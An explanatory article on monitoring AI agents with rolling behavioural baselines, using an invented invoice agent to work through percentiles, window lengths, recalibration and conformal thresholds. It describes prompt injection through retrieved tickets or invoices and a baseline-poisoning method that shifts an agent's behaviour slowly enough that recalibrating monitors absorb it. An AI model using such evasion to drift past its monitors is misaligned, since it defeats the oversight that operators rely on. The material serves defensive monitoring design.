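# Rolling behavioural baselines for AI agents: detecting drift, recalibrating thresholds and limiting slow manipulation

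## What a rolling behavioural baseline is and why it has to move

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of what an AI agent normally does, such as how many records it reads per task, which tools it calls, what it costs to run and who receives its messages. The organisation running the agent scores new behaviour against this description and investigates large departures. Software recomputes a rolling baseline at intervals from the most recent stretch of data, called the rolling window, so old observations drop out as new ones enter. Security teams used this method to monitor people's computer accounts well before language models existed. It is harder to apply to agents because their normal behaviour can change overnight for harmless reasons and outsiders can sometimes influence that behaviour.

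### What an agent is and what its logs contain

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. Given a task, the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database query or an email. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until it produces a final answer. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, stress that the model determines the actions, their order and their number at runtime, so the same agent may take different paths through the same task on different runs. One can therefore describe the spread of an agent's behaviour over many runs, but cannot check it against a single correct sequence of steps written in advance, as one could with a payroll script.

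A baseline is built from traces. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a trace as a sequence of tool calls, each with a name and arguments, followed by a final response. Monitoring platforms store much more than this. The platform in *BekchiAI* (2026) records every model call with its delay and token counts (tokens are the chunks of text by which providers bill), every tool call with its arguments and whether it succeeded, every web address contacted, every action that a policy blocked, and the outcome. Costs can be calculated from the token counts, and recipients can be read from the email tool's arguments. If the platform keeps tool results, they show how much data the agent read.

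Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a request log, released on 30 October 2026, that records each request's model, token counts, delay and error code, but not its prompts or responses. A team with only that log could build a baseline for cost and failures but couldn't track recipients or customer data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard for recording model calls in a common format, still has the status "Development".

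### An invoice agent and some statistical vocabulary

The examples from here on use an invented agent that handles invoices for a company and completes 1,000 tasks a day. The log shows how many customer records the agent read for each task, which might be 8 for a simple invoice and 60 for a disputed one.

The distribution of this count is the set of values that occur and how often each does. A percentile is a cut-off within it, so 99% of tasks fall below the 99th percentile. The invoice agent's 50th percentile, or median, is 20 records, which means half its tasks read fewer than that and half read more. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.

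Record counts make a poor bell curve, since they cannot go below zero but can run far above 20. Their logarithms often do better. Taking logarithms turns ratios into distances, so that half the usual number and twice the usual number end up equally far from the middle. For the invoice agent the natural logarithm of the count is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5. (Real counts are whole numbers and never this tidy.) One standard deviation up then means multiplying by e^0.5, about 1.65, and one down means dividing by it, so roughly 68% of tasks read between 12 and 33 records. The 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the middle:

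20 × e^(2.33 × 0.5) ≈ 64 records

About 10 of the day's 1,000 tasks will therefore read more than 64 records when nothing is wrong.

### The monitoring cycle

The cycle begins when software reads the log of each finished task and reduces it to a few numbers, or in this example just one, the number of records read. It then compares that number with the baseline. A count of 70 is above the 99th percentile, while 25 is unremarkable. If the number exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and a person or another program reviews the task. With the threshold at 64, the alarm rate (the share of observations above the threshold, whether or not anything is wrong) is 1%.

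The last step is recalibration, in which the software recomputes the baseline and its threshold from newer data every day, week or month. The observations included in the new baseline are called the admitted data. In the simplest design, these are all the observations in the window, except perhaps those from tasks that someone has confirmed as harmful.

The research institute SRI built the same cycle into NIDES, an intrusion-detection system of the 1990s. According to slides from SRI, NIDES continuously compared each user's current activity with a historical profile, raised an alarm when the two differed significantly, and updated the profiles daily while ageing the older data. Without the updates, the system would have been simpler and, for a while, safer.

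### Why a baseline that never changes fails

Suppose the invoice company buys a competitor, and the typical invoice now touches more customers. The median rises from 20 records to 30, while the spread of the logarithm stays the same. Nothing is wrong, but the old threshold of 64 now produces about 65 alarms a day instead of 10. According to Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

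A stale baseline can also miss unusual behaviour. If the median fell to 10 records, a task that read 50 would raise no alarm, even though fewer than one in a thousand legitimate tasks would now read that many.

A merger, a new customer or a new kind of document changes an agent's workload. So does the time of year. At the end of a quarter, the invoice agent may handle more disputes and read more records, then return to its usual behaviour two weeks later. Behaviour can also change because of the agent itself, and these changes have been measured.

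The model is the most disruptive part to replace. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that a monitor calibrated on Qwen 2.5 raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when applied to Llama 3.1 with matched tasks and tools. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Recalibrating on Llama 3.1 raised it to 0.885. Switching to another company's model is a bigger change than most version updates, so a typical update would probably cause fewer false alarms. But new versions come out often. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Google Cloud made Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon generally available.

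A one-line configuration change can alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting tested increased the average number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4, with the same model and surrounding software. Editing a prompt can have a similar effect. If the invoice agent's prompt is changed to require checking each customer's payment history before answering, the agent will read more records from then on.

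An agent's behaviour can also shift when its tools change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents under such changes. Adding a tool or merely rewriting a tool's description substantially lowered the agents' scores. The models could still call tools correctly, but the change disrupted a previously stable workflow, and they made many redundant errors as they resorted to trial and error. In a log, a burst of extra calls and errors looks a lot like a fault or an intrusion.

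Some of these disturbances are temporary. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tracked 20 models through changes in 18 test environments and counted tool rounds, which are turns with at least one tool call. The average rose from 10.72 per task before a change to 12.70 on the first affected task, then fell to 11.21 by the fourth, reversing about three quarters of the increase. A team that recalibrated on the first day after a change would build a temporary disturbance into its baseline. From here on, "drift" means a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's behaviour, whatever its cause.

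An organisation usually knows when its own staff edit a prompt, and *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging approvals for prompt and setting changes alongside the versions of the data index and the hosted model. Changes made by the provider are harder to track. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that an organisation's ordinary change control will not catch a provider's release, because the organisation did not make the change. The monitor then keeps comparing new behaviour with a baseline from a superseded model.

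A model may even change without an announced release. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports the same experiment run in May and June 2026 through the same dated GPT-4o endpoint. The measured effect averaged 1.176 on the paper's scale in May and was zero in all eight June runs. The paper concludes that the provider updated the model silently. This is an inference from a single case, though it is hard to see what else would cause such an abrupt change.

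### Why a baseline that follows recent data can follow an attacker

Recalibration solves the merger problem. Once the window has filled with post-merger tasks, the baseline median is 30, the threshold is 96 and alarms are back to 10 a day. Recalibration works without any information about why the numbers rose, which is both convenient and a weakness.

An attacker can change what the invoice agent does without breaking into it, because invoices come from outsiders and their text goes into the model's input. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket containing planted instructions and follows them, disclosing account data. Retrieving a ticket and answering a query are both normal actions, so the violation lies in the sequence. Mandiant (2026), Google's security consultancy, warns that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted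 agent into an unauthorised conduit.

Suppose someone with this kind of influence increases the number of records the agent reads by 5% a week, while the software recalibrates weekly on the previous week's data. Each week the agent only slightly exceeds its baseline, and the system raises about 13 alarms a day instead of the usual 10. When 10 alarms are expected, the daily count typically varies by about 3 either way, so 13 does not stand out. After a year the median task reads about 250 records, but the alarm rate has hardly changed. Deliberately feeding a baseline with data that makes later harmful behaviour look normal is called baseline poisoning.

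The arithmetic overstates the attacker's influence because it assumes they can affect every task. Someone who controls only a fraction of the invoices moves the baseline less. The attack also produces 13 alarms a day, or about 90 a week against an expected 70, and anyone who totals the alarms over several weeks could notice the persistent excess. But a business whose invoices really did grow more complex by 5% a week would produce the same excess.

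A fixed reference is a stored description of past behaviour that automatic updates do not change. It would have exposed the attack, because by the end of the year about 997 of the 1,000 daily tasks would have been raising alarms against the original threshold of 64 records. After the merger, the fixed reference also produced 65 alarms a day.

SRI's engineers noted in their slides that a user can defeat the statistical approach used in NIDES by "slowly moving to a new norm" or by slowly widening the range that counts as normal. Baselines for AI agents have the same weakness, and agents' behaviour changes more often for legitimate reasons, which makes an attacker's gradual changes easier to hide.

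The baseline has to adapt to a merger, a new model or the end of a quarter without also adapting to an attacker's manipulation, even though the record count alone may look the same in both cases. Every remedy either brings in information from outside the recent data (a fixed reference, a log of approved changes, the behaviour of similar agents, a person's judgement) or limits how fast the baseline may move, and each leads to more false alarms, longer delays or more work for staff.

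### What Amazon and Google provide

Monitoring of this kind is already in use. But Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) reported that nearly half of the security professionals in a vendor's survey called their organisations not at all effective at baselining agents.

AWS tells customers to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent, including how often it chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it hands a case to a human. It then recommends a rolling baseline, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. Performance anomalies trigger an automated investigation, behavioural ones go to a human reviewer, and security-relevant ones are escalated immediately.

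AWS recommends behavioural baselines because they catch gradual shifts that never cross a static threshold, such as a slowly rising escalation rate. But a baseline that updates every week also absorbs gradual shifts, so whether it catches one depends on how fast the shift is relative to the window. The AWS page has no advice on this, on checking data before it enters the baseline, or on deliberate attempts to move the baseline. AWS covers how to contain a misbehaving agent on a separate security page.

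Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026. It analyses logs and traces after the fact, so it does not slow the agent down. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Fast statistical and machine-learning detectors flag unusual sessions, a second layer evaluates those sessions and explains the result in plain language, and a third examines individual tool calls. Unlike the request log described earlier, Agent Anomaly Detection requires customers to record prompts and responses.

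Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. This pattern is unusual even though there may be no error or explicit breach of policy.

Google's overview does not explain how the first layer sets its baseline for normal behaviour, how much history it uses or how it updates the baseline. A customer therefore cannot tell whether the layer would still flag an inventory agent that built up to full-catalogue downloads over six months as unusual.

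## Choosing what to measure and over what window

A monitor that tracks only how many customer records an agent reads will miss an invoice agent that reads its usual 20 and emails them to a stranger. To catch this, the monitor must also track who receives the agent's emails. But each extra measurement adds false alarms, and some require storing prompts or documents that an organisation would rather not keep.

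### What each measurement can reveal

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends profiling an agent's mix of tools, call rates, arguments and costs, along with the riskiness of the material it retrieves. For the invoice agent, the main options are:

| Measurement | Example | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count per task | Records read | Bulk reading, loops | One harmful action among a normal number |
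| Rate | Tool calls per minute | Sudden bursts | Copying spread over weeks |
| Mix of tools | Share of calls that send email | A new tool or a changed role | Harmful use of the usual tools |
| Data touched | Customers, fields, recipients | An unrelated customer, a new recipient | Misuse of data the task really needs |
| Cost per task | Tokens or money | Loops, oversized inputs, model changes | Cheap harmful actions |
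| Sequence of actions | Open a customer file, then email a new address | Suspicious combinations of ordinary steps | A normal sequence with one wrong argument |

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, compared several of these measurements on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. They trained the detectors on labelled attacks, so the scores indicate how much information each measurement carries, not how well an ordinary baseline would use it. Ten general features, such as run length and tool variety, gave an AUROC of 0.830. Adding a count for each tool raised this to 0.879. A model given the order of the tool calls reached 0.936, and one given the full text reached 0.999.

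The ranking held only while the tools stayed the same. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's name at test time, as if all the tools were new, the sequence model fell to 0.674 and the detector with tool counts to 0.787. The general features don't use tool names, so they stayed at 0.830, above both. The order had already reversed when about half the tool calls involved unknown tools. An organisation that often adds tools should therefore keep some measurements that don't depend on tool names.

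The near-perfect text score is misleading because each category of run in AgentDrift came from its own template, and the detector had learned to recognise the templates. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on a second benchmark, AgentDojo.

Text can still matter a great deal. If the invoice agent paid the wrong bank account, every count would look normal. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) found that tool names, response lengths and a crude fingerprint of the arguments gave an AUROC of only 0.640 on unfamiliar tasks. Numerical summaries of the meaning of the arguments and responses raised it to 0.917. The attacks in that dataset mostly changed what the agent passed to its tools or what it got back, not its choice of tools. Even with the text, the detector caught only 37% of the attacks that altered only a tool's input.

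*Trust No Tool* (2026) found that models reading a run in order were much stronger than classifiers given summary numbers, which don't record the order of calls. But with ten tools there are 100 possible pairs of consecutive calls and 1,000 possible triples, so harmless sequences will keep appearing for the first time long after monitoring begins.

What a team can measure also depends on where it collects data. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record without seeing the prompts or the model's reasoning. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) takes most of its 16 features, such as token counts, delays and prompt lengths, from the model calls.

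### Splitting the baseline by task, hour and version

Suppose the invoice agent's 1,000 daily tasks include 24 disputes and 60 one-line invoices. The agent reads a median of 60 records per dispute and 8 per one-line invoice, and within each type the natural logarithm of the count has a standard deviation of 0.3. About 10 of the 24 disputes will then exceed the shared threshold of 64, so disputes account for nearly all of the day's 10 alarms. A one-line invoice could lead the agent to read 32 records without raising an alarm, although this should happen by chance in only about two in a million such invoices. Setting each type's threshold at its own 99th percentile would give 121 records for disputes and 16 for one-line invoices.

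A mixed baseline also reacts when only the mix changes. If the number of disputes doubles at the end of the quarter, the alarms roughly double too, even though the agent handles each dispute as before. Separate baselines avoid this, but the monitor should then track the share of disputes separately.

*MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, keeps a separate baseline for each goal so that a legitimate change of objective doesn't look like drift. Zavrak's results show what can happen without this separation. The detector without text scored 0.898 when the training and test data shared tasks and 0.640 when they did not, which suggests it had learned which tools belong to which task. Abbasi and colleagues found no such drop with simple tool counts (0.777 on familiar tasks, 0.788 on new ones), probably because all the tasks in each of their domains shared one set of tools. Separate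 baselines for each task therefore matter most where tasks use different tools.

Time of day matters mainly for rates. A hundred tool calls a minute might be routine when the morning's invoices arrive but very unusual at 3 a.m.

An agent's version should include its model, prompt, tools and settings, since a change to any of them can shift the baseline. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same coding tasks. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting a full task specification down to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%.

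Each split leaves less data in each group. Splitting 24 disputes a day by hour of day leaves about one per group per day, so collecting 100 observations in each would take more than three months. By then the provider may well have replaced the model. It is more realistic to split by task type and version, and use the hour only for rates. Pooling data across similar agents can also help, as a later section explains. The task-type label should not depend on text the sender controls, or the sender could choose the more generous threshold.

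### How long the window should be

A short window adapts quickly but gives a noisy estimate, while a long window gives a steady estimate of behaviour that may be out of date. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) makes this precise by bounding the error of an estimate from the latest r observations:

total error ≤ statistical error + drift error

Statistical error comes from having only r observations, so it shrinks as r grows. Drift error comes from including data from when behaviour was different.

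Suppose the invoice agent's typical record count grows by 0.1% a day. An average over a window describes behaviour at the window's midpoint, so a 30-day window is 15 days behind and underestimates the current count by about 1.5%. The average logarithm of the record count has a standard error of 0.5/√n for n independent tasks, which is approximately the proportional error in the median.

| Window | Tasks | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
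|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 7 days | 7,000 | 0.6% | 0.35% | 0.9% |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

A one-week window is close to ideal. If the count grew by 1% a day, the best window would be little more than a day. For disputes, which number only 24 a day, the best window would be about two weeks at the slower growth rate.

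Nobody knows the growth rate in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), whose method applies to quantities such as a mix of tools, notes that one cannot estimate drift error from the data when each moment supplies a single observation. Its algorithm and the 2023 one still choose a window automatically, and the 2023 algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best error bound without knowing the drift. Adaptive windows have also worked in practice. In *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020), replacing a fixed window of 25 traces with an adaptive one raised the F-score, which accounts for both missed changes and false detections, from 0.45 to 0.85 and cut the average detection delay by about three quarters. But an algorithm that shortens its window whenever behaviour changes will also let an attacker's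 data displace the old data sooner.

The table assumes that tasks are independent, and they often aren't. Invoices from one customer may arrive together and need similar work, so the second tells the monitor less than the first did. Suppose neighbouring tasks have a correlation of ρ, and tasks k places apart have a correlation of ρ^k. The variance of an average is then larger than for independent tasks by a factor of

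1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would estimate the average equally well:

effective n ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, 1,000 tasks count as about 333 independent tasks, and the one-day error in the table rises from 1.6% to 2.7%. At ρ = 0.9, they count as about 53. This approximation is for a mean, and extreme percentiles can behave differently. It also doesn't account for slower patterns. A 90-day window contains 90,000 tasks but perhaps only one quarter-end, so it provides very little information about how quarter-ends vary.

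Steps within a task are even less independent. *TokenCast* (2026) explains that the text from earlier steps becomes input to every later call, so one long step makes all the steps after it more expensive. A cost baseline should normally count the whole task as one observation, because treating 30 model calls as 30 independent data points would greatly overstate how much evidence the monitor has.

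### Counting time in seconds or in observations

A monitor can reduce the weight of old data gradually instead of dropping it at the edge of a window. The weight halves after a fixed half-life, which can be a period of time or a number of observations. At 1,000 tasks a day, a half-life of seven days is equivalent to one of 7,000 tasks. If a rush of invoices doubles the volume, 7,000 tasks take only three and a half days, so older behaviour loses weight twice as fast. A seven-day half-life avoids this, but after a two-week shutdown the old data has only a quarter of its former weight, and the first few new tasks have too much influence.

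The choice matters even more for scores that accumulate. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tests a monitor whose score rises when a coding agent runs into trouble and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. A score of 0.7 or more is grounds for an alarm. Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs of 25 to 59 actions each, changing only the interval between actions.

The agent's actions were identical every time. At intervals of up to 1 second, the score crossed the threshold in all 20 runs and stayed above it, with a median of 18 alarms per run. The median fell to 4 at 15 seconds and to zero at 30 seconds. The score crossed the threshold in one run at 60 seconds and in none at 150 seconds or longer.

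A simpler monitor in the same paper makes the reason easy to see. It adds 0.15 for each error and uses the same half-life and threshold. With 60 seconds between actions, the score loses 24% of its value before the next one. Even if every action failed, it would level off at

0.15 / (1 − 2^(−60/150)) ≈ 0.62

and could never reach 0.7. With 1 second between actions, it loses less than 0.5%, so even occasional errors pile up.

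Modgil also ran a CUSUM, a running total of excess errors minus a fixed allowance per action, which a later section explains. It gave the same 26 alarms at every interval because its formula does not include time. This result does not show that the alarms were useful. Another variant raised an alarm when the score first crossed the threshold, and could not raise another until the score had fallen below 0.5. This stopped the constant alarms, leaving at most three per run, but at long intervals this variant raised none too.

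Modgil includes moving-average baselines among the vulnerable monitors, which seems too broad. If every task reads 20 records, a properly weighted average is 20 whether tasks arrive every second or every hour. The interval between tasks affects how much data the average effectively uses, but it does not push the average towards a threshold as it does with a running sum.

There is little evidence on how fast real agents act. Modgil, the paper's author, timed five runs of a small, fast model, GPT-5.4-mini, on small code repositories. The median interval was 1.53 seconds and the longest was 15.87 seconds. Intervals could easily exceed 60 seconds for agents that wait for human approval, but Modgil did not measure any such agents.

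Version 2 of the paper corrects three errors. Version 1 said that a logging hook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had recorded the timings, but a purpose-built script had recorded them. It also reported a correlation of 0.530 between the intervals at which the two decaying monitors stopped alarming constantly, but this disappears after controlling for the error rate. Finally, its abstract implied that real coding agents generally act fast enough to cause constant alarms. A companion paper found that a production system with frontier models acted more slowly, and that the score never reached its maximum in the system's shorter sessions. The replay results still hold, and a team using a decaying score should at least log the time between actions.

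### How much an unchanged agent varies

An agent's behaviour varies even when neither the agent nor its task has changed, and this noise floor limits how small a change a monitor can detect. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured it by sending identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times and dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, the fraction was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, or about five and two distinct answers respectively in 20 runs. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.987 for both, so almost every answer was different.

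Nicholson compared only the wording of single-turn exchanges, so a harmless paraphrase counts as a difference. The paper also describes the Llama model inconsistently, calling it both Llama 3.1 and a Llama 3 base model. The results are a good reason not to build a baseline on exact text, but they provide little evidence about an agent's tool use.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Fewer than 5% of final answers matched exactly. On ambiguous tasks, the similarity of arguments fell to 0.52. Runs with inconsistent tool sequences failed more often, but variation in arguments had no clear connection with failure. A monitor can therefore set tighter limits on tool order than on arguments, although a changed bank account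 number matters much more than a harmless variation in a search query.

Costs also vary widely between runs. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. Variation can also be concentrated in a few tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) attributes most of its run-to-run variation to eight tasks, while the other 25 were essentially deterministic. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) accordingly recommends repeated runs for each class of scenario, taking into account what the agent has accumulated from earlier work.

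Averages are much steadier than individual results. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rate over the whole benchmark had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 across three repeated runs. The invoice agent reads more than twice the usual number of records in about 80 tasks a day, so one such task is not evidence of drift. But a 5% rise in the day's typical count, the same weekly rise that barely changed the number of alarms in the earlier example, is about three times the statistical error of 1.6%. If neighbouring tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the error is larger and the rise is less than twice the error, which makes it much easier to dismiss.

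### Before there is a baseline

A new agent has no history. The two to four weeks of data that AWS recommends would include at least 14,000 invoice tasks, but perhaps only 336 disputes and no quarter-end.

Test runs can fill part of the gap. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* suggests running the agent several times on each type of task to get a reference sequence of tools, then checking the first two calls of each live run against it. In its experiments, 60% of divergences began within those two calls. But its simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so live runs will probably vary more.

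*MI9* proposes borrowing a baseline from agents with similar objectives. Where none exists, it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as data accumulates, with general anomaly detection as a fallback. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) drafts a specification that includes protocols for exchanging baselines.

Abbasi and colleagues found limits to borrowing when they moved detectors to a domain with entirely new tools. The detector with tool counts wrongly flagged 50% to 72% of harmless runs there, up from 12% to 32% in familiar domains. Resetting its threshold on 200 unlabelled runs to match the old alarm rate reduced this to 22% to 31%. After the same fix, the sequence model detected only 12% to 27% of attacks when 2% of runs were attacks. The invoice agent would complete 200 tasks in under five hours, so a team could have a normal-looking alarm rate by the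 first afternoon and still miss most attacks.

If something is already wrong during the start-up period, the first baseline will include it as normal behaviour, and there will be no earlier record to compare it with. A person should therefore review a sample of the early tasks, including some that raised no alarm. A fixed limit, such as a ban on reading more than 200 records in one task, can apply from the first day because it needs no history.

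## Setting an alarm threshold from a percentile

The invoice agent is invented, so its distribution is known and a formula gives its threshold of 64 records. A real team has to estimate the threshold from its log of past tasks. With one day of tasks, the estimate can easily be 10% too high or too low, and the error grows if the team wants rarer alarms.

### Reading a percentile off a log

To find a percentile, sort the n record counts in the window from smallest to largest:

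x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎

The empirical percentile at level p is the value in position ⌈pn⌉ when the n values are sorted from smallest to largest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 tasks, the 99th percentile is the 990th smallest count, with ten tasks above it, and the 99.9th percentile is the 999th smallest, with one task above it. For the invoice agent, these values should be near 64 and 94 records.

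When counts are small, ties at the threshold affect the alarm rate. The 99th percentile for one-line invoices is 16 records. An alarm set for more than 16 records triggers on about 0.8% of these invoices, while one set for 16 or more triggers on about 1.4%.

The percentile determines how many alarms people will have to review. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) calls this an "inspection budget". The study's threshold was the 95th percentile of 22,605 bus trips, which produced about 57 alerts per service day, few enough for an operator to review. There was no record of which trips were truly abnormal, so the 5% could not have been an estimate of the anomaly rate.

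The Niterói study also shows how a single threshold can waste that budget. Its detector gave some bus lines high scores every day, so those lines used up most of the alerts. On the most disrupted day in the data, the shared threshold flagged 5.7% of trips, hardly more than usual. Rescaling each score relative to its own line raised the share flagged that day to 29.3%, against 6.1% overall. Disputes use up the invoice agent's alarms in the same way.

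### Why the mean plus three standard deviations works badly here

A common alternative sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity and accountability, gives the example of an agent whose delay over 30 days averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is therefore 45 milliseconds, and a reading of 280 raises an alert. In a normal distribution, about 0.13% of values exceed a threshold set this way.

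The invoice agent's record counts have a long upper tail. Their mean is about 22.7 and their standard deviation about 12.1, so the rule of three standard deviations above the mean gives a threshold of 59 records. About 15 tasks a day exceed it, compared with the one or two expected under a bell curve. A lower limit set three standard deviations below the mean would be about −14 records, so it could never raise an alarm, even if the agent stopped reading customer records.

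A single extreme value can also ruin a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation. If one task in a day of 1,000 gets stuck in a loop and reads 5,000 records, the mean plus three standard deviations jumps from 59 to about 500, but the 99th percentile moves up by at most one position in the sorted list. *VUS* (2025), a paper on measuring the accuracy of anomaly detectors, notes that a working detector's scores vary more in data with more anomalies, so a threshold based on the standard deviation rises when there are more anomalies to catch. Enough bad data can ruin a percentile threshold too, and a later section calculates how much it takes.

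Taking logarithms first, as in the original calculation of 64 records, would fix much of this, but it gives exactly the right threshold only because the logarithms in this example follow a bell curve. The empirical percentile does not require that assumption, but it is less precise.

### How precisely a log determines the threshold

The share of n independent tasks that falls at or below the true percentile varies between samples, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the percentile written as a fraction. For the 99th percentile and 1,000 tasks, this is 0.31 percentage points, or about three tasks.

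To convert an error in the share of tasks into an error in records, one needs the density f(x), which is how much the share rises for each extra record near x. Moving the threshold by a small amount Δx changes the share below it by about f(x)Δx. Dividing by the density therefore gives the standard error of the percentile:

standard error ≈ √(p(1−p)/n) / f(x)

The invoice agent's density at 64 records is about 0.00083, so roughly one task in 1,200 reads exactly 64 records. The standard error is 0.0031/0.00083, or about 3.8 records. A 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 7.4 records or 12%. A threshold estimated from one day of data could easily fall anywhere between 57 and 71 records. The monitor would raise about 18 alarms a day with a threshold of 57 and about 6 with a threshold of 71.

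| Percentile | Tasks in window | Tasks above it | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th (64 records) | 1,000 | 10 | ±12% |
| 99th (64 records) | 30,000 | 300 | ±2% |
| 99.9th (94 records) | 1,000 | 1 | ±29% |
| 99.9th (94 records) | 30,000 | 30 | ±5% |

The formula is only rough when just one task lies above the percentile, but the estimate clearly becomes less precise far out in the tail. The density there is very low, so a small error in rank becomes a large error in the number of records.

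If the logarithms were normally distributed, a threshold calculated from their mean and standard deviation would have a margin of error of about ±6% with 1,000 tasks. That is half the empirical percentile's margin, because the calculation uses every task, not just the few near the top. The smaller margin makes this method appealing when data is scarce, but if the true tail is longer than a normal distribution's, the threshold will be too low no matter how much data the team collects.

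The invoice agent's 99th percentile also needs a longer window than its median, because the statistical error is nearly four times as large. With the count growing by 0.1% a day, a one-week window was close to ideal for the median, but the best window for the 99th percentile is about two weeks. All of these margins assume independent tasks, so they will be wider if large counts arrive in clusters.

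### Thresholds with a guaranteed average alarm rate

Conformal methods turn past scores into a threshold that keeps the average alarm rate at or below a chosen level, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a target rate α, the rule is to take the

⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n past values

With 1,000 tasks and α = 1%, this is the 991st smallest value, one position above the ordinary 99th percentile.

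If nothing distinguishes the new task from the 1,000 past ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions when all are ranked by value. It exceeds the 991st smallest past value only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. The same reasoning gives 11/1,001, or about 1.1%, for the ordinary 99th percentile. This difference matters little with 1,000 past tasks but a lot with 100.

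The rule also requires a minimum sample size. With 99 observations and α = 1%, the threshold is the largest observed value. With 98, it would be the 99th smallest of 98 values, which doesn't exist. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 observations. At 24 disputes a day, the invoice agent would supply 99 disputes in just over four days, but 999 would take about six weeks.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to any detector that scores each observation. Its method is called split-conformal because it splits the normal data in two. One part trains the detector, and the other, the calibration set, supplies the scores for the threshold. A detector has adapted to its training data and usually scores it as less unusual than new normal data, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low. A plain record count involves no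 training, so all the data can serve as the calibration set.

Each new task then gets a p-value, calculated by adding one to the number of calibration tasks at least as extreme and dividing the sum by n + 1. Suppose the agent reads 70 records in a new task, and it read at least that many in six of the 1,000 calibration tasks. The p-value is 7/1,001, or about 0.7%, so the task raises an alarm at α = 1%.

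This guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the order of the observations, including the new one, would not change their joint distribution. Independent tasks from an unchanging agent satisfy it, but a merger, a new model or an approaching quarter-end breaks it. In the earlier example, a threshold meant to flag 1% of tasks flagged about 6.5% after the merger. *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (2025) likewise criticises the fixed 99th percentile because it cannot adapt to a change of regime. Adaptive conformal methods, explained in the section on recalibration, relax the assumption by adjusting the threshold as alarms come in. The guarantee usually also assumes that the calibration set is clean, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) notes.

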